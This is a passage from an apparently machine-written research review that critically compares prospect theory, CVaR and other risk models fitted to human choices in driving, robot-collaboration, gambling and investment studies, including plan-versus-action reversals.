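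In separate questions where one option was much better on average, people chose it 93 per cent of the time, so they were not answering carelessly. A mistaken belief about the light also can't explain the choices of people who had just read the true probability. Their choices could still reflect consequences that the survey left out. It scored outcomes only by the ticket and the late fee, but running a red light is also illegal and can kill someone. A risk-neutral person who takes that into account may well stop, even though at 5 per cent the ticket costs only $25 on average.

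Kwon and colleagues fitted prospect theory and the risk-neutral Boltzmann model to the proportions of people who stopped and accelerated. They measured misfit with the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when the predicted proportions are closer to the real ones. Prospect theory scored −5.7 on average and the Boltzmann model −3.3. The whole difference came from the low-risk questions. When the risk was 95 per cent, and stopping was also the best choice on average, the two models did equally well.

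This result was almost guaranteed. When most people choose the option with the lower expected reward, the closest the Boltzmann model can get is an even split. The prospect-theory model has six parameters to match one proportion in each condition. Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same answers they had used to fit them, so the test did not penalise the extra flexibility. Their fitted curves also differ between the two levels of risk, with drivers averse to risk at 5 per cent and neutral at 95. A single set of parameters that explained both levels would have been stronger evidence.

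### A robot that expects caution

The same paper reports a study in which a person and a robot arm stack cups together. They can build a stable tower worth 20 points, or an unstable one that is worth 105 points but falls four times out of five, so it earns 21 points on average. A large majority of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower, and prospect theory again fitted better, with a score of −8.7 against −1.3.

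The reported significance tests overstate how certain this is. The test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters that the fitting algorithm drew, not the number of people. It shows that the algorithm's draws agree with one another, but doesn't measure whether another 50 people would choose the same way.

The choice of tower is also poor evidence for prospect theory in particular. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the unstable tower is equivalent to about 22.8 certain points, so the theory predicts that people will build it and needs other parameters to fit the data. Much simpler models also predict the stable tower, because the two options are so close in value. Expected utility does so with any exponent below 0.97, as does CVaR at any α below 0.988. The study shows that people were slightly cautious, which nearly every risk-sensitive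 model can fit.

Ten other people then built towers with the real robot, after ten practice rounds. In the final rounds they chose the stable tower 75 per cent of the time. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, it reached for cups that fitted the stable tower and got in people's way less often. People finished sooner, and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also rated this robot as more efficient, although their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance. These tests measured people's actual behaviour and show the practical value of expecting caution, but a robot that assumed everyone would build the stable tower would have reached for the same cups.

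### The maze test

Kwon and colleagues report their most demanding test in an appendix. They had 17 people play two maze games, fitted the models to each person's moves in one game, and predicted that person's moves in the other. Players had two minutes per game. They could see the rewards in two versions of each maze and knew they had a 95 per cent chance of being in the first and a 5 per cent chance of being in the second. Prospect theory gave the held-out moves a higher likelihood than the Boltzmann model did, and the difference was statistically significant across players.

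In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over 2 certain points, although the chance was worth only 1.25 points on average. Fifteen players chose about 0.9 certain points over a path that gave 1.6 points but carried a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, although the risky path was worth more on average.

Players thus gambled on an unlikely gain and avoided an unlikely loss, which is half of the fourfold pattern. The 1992 parameters predict both majority choices. Under them, the 5 per cent chance of 25 points is worth about 2.5 certain points, and the path with the possible loss of 10 has a negative value. Neither CVaR nor a utility curve that flattens out can explain the first choice.

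This makes the maze better evidence for probability weighting than the yellow light or the cups, even though it involves no driving. The study is still small, and the only alternative model in it is risk-neutral. The time limit may also have affected people's choices. Someone who cannot work out the value of every route in two minutes may head for the largest number on the map, which an analyst would interpret as overweighting a small chance.

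### Merging at a roundabout

People may behave differently on a real road than in simulators and surveys. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) fitted prospect theory to recorded traffic. They used 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout entrance where drivers do not have to stop, and predicted whether the entering driver would go ahead of the car already on the roundabout or wait for it.

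In their model, the outcome of waiting is certain, while going ahead is a gamble because the other driver may not give way and the entering driver may have to brake. Sun and colleagues first used ordinary IRL to estimate a reward for speed, smoothness and safety from stretches of driving that involved no such decision. They then computed the best path for each combination of decisions and scored it with this reward. Finally, they fitted the exponent α of the value function and the parameter γ of the weighting function to the drivers' actual decisions.

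The fitted prospect theory model predicted 95.45 per cent of decisions correctly, while a rule that compares how soon each car will reach the crossing point got 81.82 per cent right. These figures would match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22. If the test was that size, the model's advantage over the rule amounts to three decisions. A neural network reached 97 per cent, but only when Sun and colleagues shuffled one-second clips at random, which put clips of the same encounter in both the training data and the test data. When they kept each encounter whole, the network got 65 per cent right.

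Sun and colleagues did not test an expected-utility version of their own model, which they could have done by setting α and γ to 1. The timing rule has no estimated reward, so their model's improvement over it may come from the reward rather than from prospect theory. The fitted α is 0.983, which makes the value function almost linear. The reference point is zero and the rewards are positive, so loss aversion has no effect, as in Tian and colleagues' game. Any contribution from prospect theory must therefore come from the weighting function, where the fitted γ is 0.674.

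This value is close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, and Sun and colleagues take it as a sign that drivers overestimate unlikely events. But the probabilities here are not stated odds or observed frequencies. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of the other driver giving way is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(T − T′))

where T and T′ are the times in seconds that the entering car and the other car need to reach the crossing point. If the entering car is two seconds later, p is 12 per cent, and the fitted weighting function raises it to 19. If it is two seconds earlier, p is 88 per cent, and the function lowers it to 74. Real drivers' willingness to give way might simply depend less sharply on timing than the formula assumes. In that case the weighting function would be correcting the analyst's probabilities, and the drivers' own estimates could be accurate.

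The printed formula for the value of going ahead adds to the doubt because it weights the case where the other driver yields by 1 − w(p), although p is the probability of yielding. This looks like a misprint, but if the calculation used the same formula, γ does not measure what it appears to.

### Later work on driving and risk

A recent survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), lists prospect theory among the established ways to model drivers. It notes that a few parameters can produce both cautious and aggressive driving without a separate reward function for each style. But it also notes that these parameters are difficult to estimate from driving data, and that the models cover single decisions and leave out how choices develop over time. The study by Sun and colleagues, which the survey cites, has both problems.

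Recent driving research uses CVaR mainly to make decisions for the automated vehicle. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) generates several candidate paths, simulates how traffic might respond to each, and ranks them by a score that combines the average outcome with the average of the worst outcomes. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains a driving policy to choose the action with the best CVaR. The level α in such systems sets how careful the vehicle should be, rather than estimating how careful human drivers are. Good performance on the road would not show that people use CVaR.

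Jensen, Luster and colleagues use "risk" to mean something closer to a penalty. In *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, they recorded six students driving a simulated night-time course with four tyres lying in the road. Their model gives each position a danger score that rises near an obstacle or away from the centre of the lane, and it assumes that drivers usually choose actions that lead to low scores. The driver faces no uncertain outcomes, so this is ordinary IRL with a penalty for being close to obstacles. The penalty is similar to the preference for keeping a distance that the features in the car-following study could not express.

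The model of Jensen and colleagues predicted a car's position to within a few metres up to 20 seconds ahead. A penalty for closeness can evidently reproduce a lot of careful steering without any risk measure. The model was less successful at predicting when drivers would speed up or slow down, even on an empty road. Anyone who adds such a penalty to the car-following baseline would therefore have to check how well it predicts braking and acceleration, which are harder for the driver when the car ahead is unpredictable.

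## What did sequential gambling and investment tasks find?

In gambling tasks, unlike the driving studies, the researcher sets the payoffs in money or points and doesn't have to infer how much drivers want to avoid a collision. But in several of these tasks people had to discover the odds as they played, so a fitted risk attitude may partly describe how they learn. Researchers who also asked people for their plans found a large, systematic reversal in which most people intend to stop if they lose and carry on if they win, but then do the opposite.

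### Investing in a made-up stock market

Shen and colleagues asked 30 young adults to play stockbrokers while a scanner recorded their brain activity. At each step they invested between 0 and 3 euros in a stock, and their gain or loss was the price change multiplied by the investment. The game had seven states with different price movements, and investing 2 or 3 euros led to a bolder path through these states than investing 0 or 1. Each participant played 80 rounds of three decisions.

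The boldest path earned 90 per round on average, with a standard deviation of 14.9. The most cautious path lost 9.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. Towards the end of the game, 17 people mostly followed the boldest path, 6 the most cautious one, and 7 had no clear preference.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the standard model, in which people maximise expected reward, fails for more than 40 per cent of their subjects. But if the published means and deviations capture all the variation, risk aversion alone explains the six cautious players poorly. With bell-shaped returns, even the worst 1 per cent of rounds on the boldest path would earn about 50 on average. A player who invested nothing would also follow the cautious path and end every round with exactly zero, so players didn't have to accept that path's average loss to be safe. The six had probably not learned what the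 bolder path offered.

Shen and colleagues fitted three learning models to each person's choices. The first was ordinary Q-learning. The second applied a prospect-theory value function to each reward, and the third applied it to the surprise, the difference between what happened and what the person expected. They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The reward version's BIC was 23.10 lower than ordinary Q-learning's, and the surprise version's was 500.14 lower. If these are totals for the 30 people, the surprise version's BIC was about 17 points lower per person, after a penalty of about 16 for its three extra parameters.

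This is good evidence that a curve applied to surprises describes the choices better than one applied to rewards. It is weaker evidence about risk, because the curve also controls how fast people learn. With an exponent of 0.5, a surprise 16 times as large changes the estimate only 4 times as much, so people who pay relatively little attention to extreme results would produce a similar fit, whatever their attitude to risk. After each decision, the screen also showed the most the person could have earned, so they could learn about investments they had not made, but the models update only the chosen investment.

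Most of the fitted exponents were below 1 for both good and bad surprises, which matches the shape of prospect theory's value function. Shen and colleagues also computed the gap between each person's subjective average of past rewards and the true average, as a share of the range of rewards. The gap was small for people on the boldest path. The others' subjective averages were too low by about 10 per cent of the range.

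The brain data are consistent with the risk-sensitive model but provide little evidence about the shape of the curve. The model's Q-values correlated with activity in the insula, striatum and cingulate cortex, while those from ordinary Q-learning predicted no activity even at a lenient threshold. Its surprises correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier studies link to reward. However, the surprises also correlated above 0.7 with the rewards themselves, so this second result could simply reflect winning and losing. It would also be useful to compare the risk-sensitive model with a simpler one that sets both exponents to 1 and allows different learning rates for good and bad surprises. Shen and colleagues describe this simpler model, which other researchers had already used, but do not report how well it fits.

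### Caution that looks like habit

People often repeat an earlier choice even when another option seems better. Psychologists call this perseveration and usually model it with its own parameter. Gagne and Dayan found that some of it may be risk aversion.

The reanalysis covered 792 people who had made 200 pairs of choices in the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. The first choice leads to one of two states, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. In that state the person picks one of two coloured squares and may win. Each square's chance of winning drifts separately over time, so people have to keep learning.

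In Gagne and Dayan's model, a person estimates each square's chance of winning and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty shrinks when they choose the square and grows when they don't. They rank the squares by CVaR, which here is the average over the worst fraction α of their beliefs about the chance of winning.

Suppose someone believes that a familiar square wins 40 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that a neglected square wins 50 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 28 points. If both beliefs are normally distributed, CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. The CVaR is therefore 0.14 for the familiar square and 0.01 for the neglected one, so a person who chooses by CVaR stays with the familiar square. An analyst who compares only the averages will attribute this choice to habit or to slow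 learning from recent losses.

Gagne and Dayan simulated this effect. After a run of bad results, a risk-neutral agent switched to the other option on trial 10. Agents with α of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. When they fitted a risk-neutral model to choices simulated with a low α and no perseveration, the fitted model included perseveration anyway, and its learning rate was too low.

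As expected, adding α raised the estimated learning rates and lowered the estimated perseveration in the human data among people whom the CVaR model classed as significantly risk-averse. Many of them had an α below 0.2. Some perseveration remained, and removing the perseveration parameter made the fit worse.

The overall gain was small, with the average BIC falling from 371.5 to 368.8 and the CVaR model fitting better for 40.2 per cent of people. When Gagne and Dayan simulated choices from the fitted model and refitted it to them, the rank correlation between the original and recovered α was 0.71, so the individual estimates are only moderately reliable. Their simulations also show that fitting a model without risk aversion makes risk aversion look like habit, but they don't test the reverse possibility that fitting a CVaR model might make some habit look like risk aversion.

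The fitted α also doesn't measure attitudes to known odds, because those attitudes can't affect the choice when each square either wins or doesn't. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their α covers ambiguity as well as risk, but in this task it measures only ambiguity aversion.

### Pumping up balloons

Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to a game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. The player earns 10 points for each pump of a balloon and can cash in at any time, but loses the points if the balloon bursts. The bursting point is equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128, so the expected gain from another pump stays positive until about the 64th.

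The 23 students in Beijing played 30 balloons each and pumped each one 29.04 times on average. Bursts cut some attempts short, so the students must have been aiming slightly higher. They lost about 26 per cent of the balloons, as we would expect from someone who always planned to stop at 33 pumps.

Several risk models could explain a plan to stop at 33 pumps, if the students knew the odds. A student who uses CVaR to evaluate the whole balloon once (static evaluation) plans to stop at 64α pumps, which gives α = 0.52. A student who re-applies CVaR before every pump (stage-by-stage evaluation) continues until the number of pumps divided by the number of bursting points left exceeds α, which gives α = 0.35. The inferred α therefore depends on the type of evaluation here too.

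Prospect theory's predictions depend even more on this choice. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, it predicts that a player who plans once at the start and treats all points as gains will aim for about 80 pumps, while one who judges one pump at a time and regards the points on the balloon as already theirs will stop after 16. The students' behaviour lies between these predictions.

Liu, Wu and Liu use maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann rule to whole sequences of actions, and do not fit a risk measure. The reward is a weighted sum of 11 features. One is the current number of pumps, and another is how often the player has reached this number before. Six record whether the player burst a balloon or stopped at this number on each of the last three balloons. The other three mark the average points at which the player's balloons burst, at which the player cashed in, and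 at which either happened.

Liu, Wu and Liu split the players at the median into a bolder group, which averaged 38.78 pumps, and a more cautious group, which averaged 18.42. The current number of pumps had more weight in the bolder group's reward. The cautious group's reward depended more on where the last balloon had burst and where balloons had ended on average. They interpret this as two ways of making risky decisions.

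That interpretation is partly circular, since a model fitted to people who pumped a lot will assign high reward to high pump counts. The fitted reward also combines the value of points with memories of recent balloons and beliefs about when the next one will burst, so an analyst could not use it to predict what the same person would do if told that all balloons burst before the 40th pump. The average log-likelihood on test data was −0.89 for the bolder group and −1.4 for the cautious group, but there was no other model to compare these with. Liu, Wu and Liu also suggest that the students, who did not know the odds, never learned the true rewards.

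### Choices that depend on past winnings

Lazzati and Metelli told 15 members of their laboratory all the odds and payoffs of a five-step problem and asked what they would do at each point, with no real money involved. A player starts on the second of four levels and has three options at each step. Staying put pays a fixed amount for each level, from €0 on the lowest to €500 on the highest. Trying to climb pays nothing and succeeds one time in three. Cashing in pays double the fixed amount but carries a one in five chance of dropping a level.

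Lazzati and Metelli varied how much the players had already earned, and 10 of the 15 changed their answers in response. This supports models that apply a utility curve to total earnings. It counts against nested coherent measures, which ignore past winnings, and against the surprise-based learning rule, which ignores them once learning is complete. However, the survey format may have encouraged the effect, since people who answer the same question with different earnings may assume that earnings should matter.

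The researchers then tested which utility curve fitted the answers. For each curve, they measured how far each person's plan fell short of the best plan, as a percentage of the best plan's expected utility.

| Utility curve | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| The person's own, from separate gambles | 22% |
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

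The comparison favours the square root because it compresses differences in money, which has little to do with risk. A plan that secures half as much money as the best plan falls short by 50 per cent with a linear curve but only 29 per cent with a square root. Converting each person's linear shortfall in this way gives an average of about 16 per cent, so most of the improvement from 28 to 13 per cent could come from how Lazzati and Metelli measured it.

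Each participant's personal curve came from asking what chance of winning €5,000 they would consider as good as various sure amounts. The personal curves did worse than the square root for 12 of the 15 participants, although for one participant the personal curve reduced the shortfall from 25 to 2 per cent. All four curves fitted two other participants' answers almost perfectly, so those answers provide almost no evidence about their attitude to risk.

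### A gambler who changes the plan

None of these four tasks compares a person's plan with what they later do. The best-known theoretical prediction about this comes from *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012), which showed that someone who follows prospect theory may enter a casino that offers only symmetric bets with zero or negative expected value, and may then abandon their initial strategy.

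Hu (2016) describes the model in *Optimal exit time from casino gambling*. The gambler can bet up to five times and chooses when to stop so as to maximise the prospect-theory value of their total winnings or losses since arriving. Barberis compares gamblers who don't foresee that they will change their minds with gamblers who do, and lets some of the latter commit to their original plan.

An example with $1 bets on a fair coin shows how the change happens. Suppose the gambler has the 1992 parameters but a milder loss aversion of 1.5. A single bet has a value of −0.26, so they would refuse it. A plan to bet up to five times and leave after the first loss has a value of 0.05, so they would start betting. The chance of winning all five bets is only 3 per cent, but its decision weight is 10 per cent.

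| Decision | Value before the first toss | Value when the decision arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a fifth time after four wins | 0.05 | 3.26 |
| Leave after four wins | 0.01 | 3.39 |
| Bet once more after losing the first toss | −0.07 | −1.25 |
| Leave after losing the first toss | 0.05 | −1.50 |

The gambler plans to bet after four wins and to leave after an early loss, but does the opposite in both cases. After four wins, the last toss is an even chance rather than part of an unlikely streak, and the weighting function underweights even chances. After a loss, the value function makes it attractive to risk a second dollar to win back the first.

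Economists call the original plan a loss-exit strategy and the actual behaviour a gain-exit strategy. According to He, Hu and colleagues, Barberis found this switch for a large range of parameters when the gambler does not foresee it. Later theory predicted that, with continuous betting and no deadline, an unaware gambler with these preferences continues until bankrupt, whether they win or lose along the way. The predicted behaviour depends on the horizon as well as on the preferences.

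### Plans and actions in a brokerage and a laboratory

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, tested these predictions on about 190,000 customers of an online brokerage. When traders open a position, the brokerage requires them to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which they will sell. They can later change these limits or close the position manually, so the records show both their initial plans and whether they followed them.

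Most traders set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. Following these plans would have produced many small losses and a few large gains. But as prices fell, they raised the loss they would accept, and they sold winning positions before the price reached the gain limit. By the time they closed their positions, the great majority had a smaller limit for gains than for losses, and the results were many small gains and a few large losses.

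A trader may have good reasons to revise a plan, such as news about the company, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,621 participants. Participants could accept or refuse a fair bet with equal gains and losses. Some saw the bet once, and others saw it as part of a long series that they could leave at any time. A third group saw the series but first had to set binding limits on their gains and losses.

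More than 80 per cent of the binding plans were loss-exit strategies, and only 7 per cent were gain-exit strategies. On average, people were willing to continue until they had won over three times as much as they were willing to lose. By contrast, people without binding limits were significantly more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

People were also more willing to accept the bet as part of a series than on its own, as Barberis had predicted. To test whether people liked the series for its small chance of a large win, Heimer and colleagues offered another group a choice of two single gambles and a sure payment. One gamble had the distribution of results that participants' plans would have produced, and the other had the distribution their actual choices produced. A large majority chose the gamble based on the plans.

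Some people seem to expect their own reversal, since more people started betting when they could commit to a plan. But their foresight was limited. In another version, people who set limits they could ignore were as likely to start betting as people with binding limits, but most of them then broke their plans.

### What the reversals rule out

A person who uses CVaR has no reason to enter a series of fair bets and would at best be indifferent between betting and not betting. Every strategy for such a series has an average result of zero, and the CVaR of a gamble is never better than its average. The same is true whether the person commits to a plan, re-applies the same α or uses a nested measure, and it is also true for every mixture of CVaRs.

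CVaR also fails to predict participants' plans. A committed person's α rises after bad luck, so they would plan to take more risk after losses, but most participants planned to stop. Someone who re-applies α or uses a nested measure ignores past winnings, so they have no reason to treat a win differently from a loss.

Prospect theory also fails to predict the reversal if the person applies it afresh at each stage, because they then keep to their plans. It does fit in the form used in Barberis's model, where the person evaluates total winnings since the start, re-evaluates them after each bet and does not fully foresee the effect of doing so. Heimer and colleagues derived the predictions of several alternatives and report that neither a curved utility function alone nor probability weighting without a reference point can explain both the plans and the actions.

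A nested model fitted to the actions in these experiments might describe well when people stop, but it would wrongly predict which limits they set or whether they would pay for commitment.

### Other reasons for changing course

Learning is a serious alternative explanation for the brokerage results. A trader who holds on to a falling stock may have learned something since setting the limit, and may believe that the price will recover. In the laboratory, the bet was fair and stayed the same, so people had much less to learn. But the observed pattern of continuing after losses and stopping after wins could still come from a belief about probabilities rather than an attitude to risk, if people thought that a win was due after several losses.

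Fatigue is a less convincing explanation for the difference between winners and losers. It could lead more people to stop early, but a tired or bored person has the same reason to leave a long series after a win as after a loss.

Changing reference points are harder to rule out. If people accept a gain at once and start counting from the new total, the next bet looks like a single fair bet, which many people refuse, so they stop after winning. If they are slower to accept a loss, they will keep betting in the hope of getting back to zero. Heimer and colleagues argue that their results do not fit people who simply fail to foresee that their reference point will move. Their argument does not settle whether the reference point moves more after gains than after losses. An experimenter could test this by asking people after each bet what result would feel like breaking even.

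The main laboratory comparison is also between different people, because those with binding limits could not deviate from them. The version with nonbinding limits is better evidence because it recorded the same people's plans and deviations. Even there, asking people for a limit may make them think about the whole series of bets, while each later choice draws their attention to a single bet, so the reversal could come partly from how the question was asked.

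An analyst who saw only the actions would infer that people like frequent small wins and accept rare large losses. The plans, and the choices between single gambles, suggest the opposite preference. Heimer and colleagues argue, based on a separate study that presented the same decisions in different ways, that the plans better reflect what people want. If they are right, IRL applied to a gambler's recorded bets would recover the risk attitude the gambler had hoped not to act on.

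## Which risk model fits human choices best?

No published study appears to have fitted both a coherent risk measure and prospect theory to the same people's choices in a sequential task. The driving and gambling studies mostly compared one risk model with the risk-neutral baseline, so they do not show which risk model fits better. The closest evidence comes from experiments on single gambles. Prospect theory fits those choices well when people know the odds. When people do not know the odds, some seem to judge a bet by its worst case, as a coherent measure requires, and others by something nearer its best case.

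### What a fair comparison needs

Most risk-sensitive models, including CVaR and prospect theory, reduce to the baseline at particular parameter values. Such a model will fit the estimation data at least as well as the baseline, provided the search finds its best parameters. In *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008) give the extreme case of a theory, "the decision-maker chooses something", that explains all the data and has no value. They also distrust significance tests because no theory is exactly true, so with enough data a test will reject the simpler theory even if the richer one hardly improves the predictions.

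One remedy is to charge for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded choices. With 162 choices, each extra parameter must raise ln L by 2.54 to pay for itself. For one person in Hey and colleagues' experiment, expected utility reached −16.39 with four parameters and cumulative prospect theory reached −3.86 with nine. The richer model made the choices more than 250,000 times as likely, yet its gain of 12.53 fell just short of the 12.72 that five parameters cost. The penalty is crude, because it counts parameters without asking how much freedom each one adds.

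Predicting new choices is a more direct test. But new choices can be later choices by the same person, choices on different problems or choices by different people, and the best model may depend on which of these is tested. The test data must also be separate from the data used for fitting. In *Beyond analytic bounds*, Agassi and Plonsky (2024) rechecked a large comparison of models and dropped four datasets. In one, participants had answered many of the problems twice, so the same problem could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. In the other three, the problem labels did not match the original experiment.

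If one model in a comparison can fit a person's beliefs about the odds, the others must be able to as well. In the car-following study, only the risk-sensitive model could. A risk-sensitive model must also be compared with more than the risk-neutral baseline, because any model with a parameter for caution will beat that baseline when most people are cautious.

For single gambles with known odds, every mixture of CVaRs is a special case of cumulative prospect theory with a linear value function, no loss aversion and a sufficiently flexible weighting function. The weighting function for losses is the concave function g that defines the mixture, and for gains it is 1 − g(1 − p). Prospect theory in this flexible form must therefore fit the estimation data at least as well as a mixture of CVaRs, so the useful test is whether new predictions get worse when the analyst imposes the restrictions that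 reduce it to such a mixture. This test requires choices that the restrictions affect, such as the earlier one between a sure loss of 45 and an even chance of losing 100.

### A wrong model that finds the right route

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the effect of fitting the wrong value function. They simulated an agent in their grid world for whom losses counted twice as much as gains, with exponents of 0.9 for losses and 0.7 for gains. They fitted three value functions to 10,000 trajectories. The table gives the average error in the choice probabilities and its standard deviation across squares.

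| Fitted curve | Average error | Variation between squares | Most likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prospect | 0.015 | 0.013 | correct |
| Smoothed prospect | 0.015 | 0.013 | correct |
| Exponential (entropic risk) | 0.054 | 0.118 | correct |

Matching an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify the model behind it. The exponential curve predicts the agent's usual route correctly, so an analyst who checked only the route would have no reason to reject it. But that curve bends the same way everywhere, which implies a single attitude to risk, whereas the agent was risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses.

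The large variation suggests that the exponential model was accurate in most squares and badly wrong in a few. More data would hardly have helped. Ratliff and Mazumdar also fitted the exponential curve to an agent that really had one, and the trend in those results implies an error of about 0.0003 at 10,000 trajectories. Almost all of the 0.054 error must therefore come from the exponential curve having the wrong shape.

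They could measure these errors only because they had built the agent and knew its true choice probabilities. With a real person, the analyst sees only individual choices. Suppose the person takes an option 60 per cent of the time, and a wrong model predicts 65 per cent. On average, the data would need to include about 850 such choices to favour the correct model by 100 to 1. The car-following study had 51 test segments per driver, so it could have distinguished two good models only if their predictions differed by much more than 5 percentage points.

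### Worst cases and weighted probabilities

The experiment by Hey and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing the two classes of model. They asked 48 people to bet on the colour of a ball from a Bingo Blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps pink, blue and yellow table-tennis balls moving. Participants who saw 10 balls could count them, but those who saw 20 or 40 could not, so they faced ambiguous odds without a hidden urn that they might suspect was rigged. Each person made 162 choices between two bets that paid −£10, £10 or £100 depending on the colour, and the researchers played out one of the chosen bets for real money.

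They fitted 12 models to each person separately. Four of them matter most here:

- Expected utility treats the person's beliefs about the three colours as free parameters.
- Max-min expected utility gives each colour a minimum probability and assigns whatever is left to the colour that is worst for the bet. With minimums of 0.1 for pink, 0.4 for blue and 0.2 for yellow, the remaining 0.3 goes to pink if pink loses money and to blue if blue does.
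- Max-max expected utility takes the best case instead.
- Prospect theory, in the version they used, gives each colour a weight, and the three weights need not add up to one. It has no reference point.

Max-min expected utility is a coherent risk measure applied to utilities, with the permitted probabilities as its envelope.

The best models by the BIC were this version of prospect theory and decision field theory. Decision field theory resembles expected utility but assumes that people make more mistakes when the two bets differ more in what they pay for each colour. Hey and colleagues dismissed cumulative prospect theory, probably because the BIC penalty for its nine parameters was too large.

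Max-min expected utility and the fitted version of prospect theory have five parameters each, so one can compare their published fits person by person without a penalty for extra parameters. Prospect theory fits better for 27 people and max-min for 14, with seven ties. For six of the 27, the reported max-min fit is worse than the expected utility fit. Expected utility is a special case of max-min, so the search presumably missed max-min's best parameters for these six. Among the other 42 people, prospect theory makes the choices at least ten times as likely as max-min does for 13, and the reverse is true for two.

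For 12 of those 13 people, max-max expected utility fits as well as prospect theory to two decimal places. Their choices are evidence against worst-case evaluation, and hence against a coherent risk measure. But they do not show that these people weight probabilities as prospect theory describes, because optimism about unknown odds explains the same choices equally well.

These results show how well the models fit the choices used to estimate them, but Hey and colleagues found that the best-fitting model often wasn't the best at predicting other choices. When they fitted the models to 152 choices and held out 10, the model with the best BIC also predicted the held-out choices best for 30 of the 48 people. When they held out 20, this was true for only half of the people.

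The ranking had changed by the time Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2010) published the paper under the same title. The best models overall were now max-min expected utility, max-max expected utility and a weighted average of the two, and prospect theory was no longer among the leaders. A single answer can distort averages across people. One person's answer to one question accounted for 398 of the 401 units of log-likelihood that max-min expected utility lost in predicting that person's choices, and the researchers left that person out of the averages.

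The results therefore support the idea of a set of distributions better than the rule of always taking the worst one. An analyst who fits a coherent measure to an optimist will get either a small envelope, which looks like risk neutrality, or an envelope that excludes the true odds. However, nobody in this experiment could lose more than the £10 participation fee, and optimism about drawing a ball may not extend to the risk of a crash.

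### Large collections of gambles

With only a few dozen gambles, a model can fail because the researcher chose the wrong curve for it. Peterson et al. (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, avoided this with data on more than ten thousand problems. They arranged theories so that each contained the simpler ones, and let neural networks find the best version of each. For expected utility, the probability of choosing gamble A is proportional to

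exp( η Σ_i u(x_i) p_i )

where η plays the part of the consistency parameter β. The network learns the whole curve u instead of a single exponent. If the best possible curve still predicts worse than a model that also transforms probabilities, then expected utility itself is at fault.

Peterson et al. recovered several historical discoveries about risky choice in this way. They also found that existing theories could be improved, and proposed a more accurate model called the Mixture of Theories.

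Later analysis showed a bias in this huge dataset. Participants' choices were unusually close to an even split even when one gamble was plainly better, possibly because they made more mistakes. Adding such noise to a neural network trained on laboratory choices improved its predictions of this dataset. Differences in carelessness between two groups can therefore be mistaken for differences in how they evaluate risk.

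Agassi and Plonsky worked with smaller experiments. In an earlier comparison of 58 models, by He, Analytis and Bhatia in 2022, a version of cumulative prospect theory predicted best, both for gambles with only gains and for gambles that mixed gains and losses. The comparison left out models that need simulation to make a prediction. One of these, BEAST, had won two open prediction competitions. In the first, the error of the best version of prospect theory was 87 per cent higher than BEAST's.

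BEAST assumes that people imagine a few possible outcomes of each option and tend to choose the option that does better in this small sample. Sometimes they sample from the stated odds. At other times they treat all outcomes as equally likely, look only at the worst outcome, or notice only whether they would win or lose. The original model adds the difference between the options' expected values to this comparison. BEAST does not use a fixed curve to transform payoffs or probabilities.

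Agassi and Plonsky tested BEAST and AdaBEAST, a more flexible version they built for the test, on the 1,565 problems in the 15 sound datasets. Prospect theory kept its lead when the models predicted new choices by the same people whose earlier choices had been used to fit them. On mixed gambles, AdaBEAST came fifth, with a mean squared error 0.0054 higher than prospect theory's. (Guessing 50 per cent every time gives an error of 0.25.) On gambles with only gains, it came tenth, although its gap to prospect theory could have been due to chance.

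The lead shrank when the models predicted the choices of people outside the data used to fit them. On mixed gambles, the gap between AdaBEAST and prospect theory fell to 0.0016, too small to distinguish from zero, and on gains another theory came first. AdaBEAST also beat all 58 models on the only two datasets that contained only randomly selected problems. Researchers had designed many of the other problems to bring out particular effects, which may favour models built to explain those effects.

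Prospect theory predicts the choices of people it was fitted to very well, but a model without its value curve or its probability-weighting curve does nearly as well, and sometimes better. For IRL, this makes good predictions weaker evidence that a model describes the psychological mechanism behind those choices.

Ranking models by their average fit can also mislead an analyst who wants to model one driver or one investor. *To each their own theory* reports that when more than 20 theories were tested on each of 300 people, almost every theory was the best for someone. The Mixture of Theories explained the most, and prospect theory also did well. An analyst with enough data on one person should therefore fit several models to that person rather than adopt the one that fits best on average.

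### Where each model is strongest

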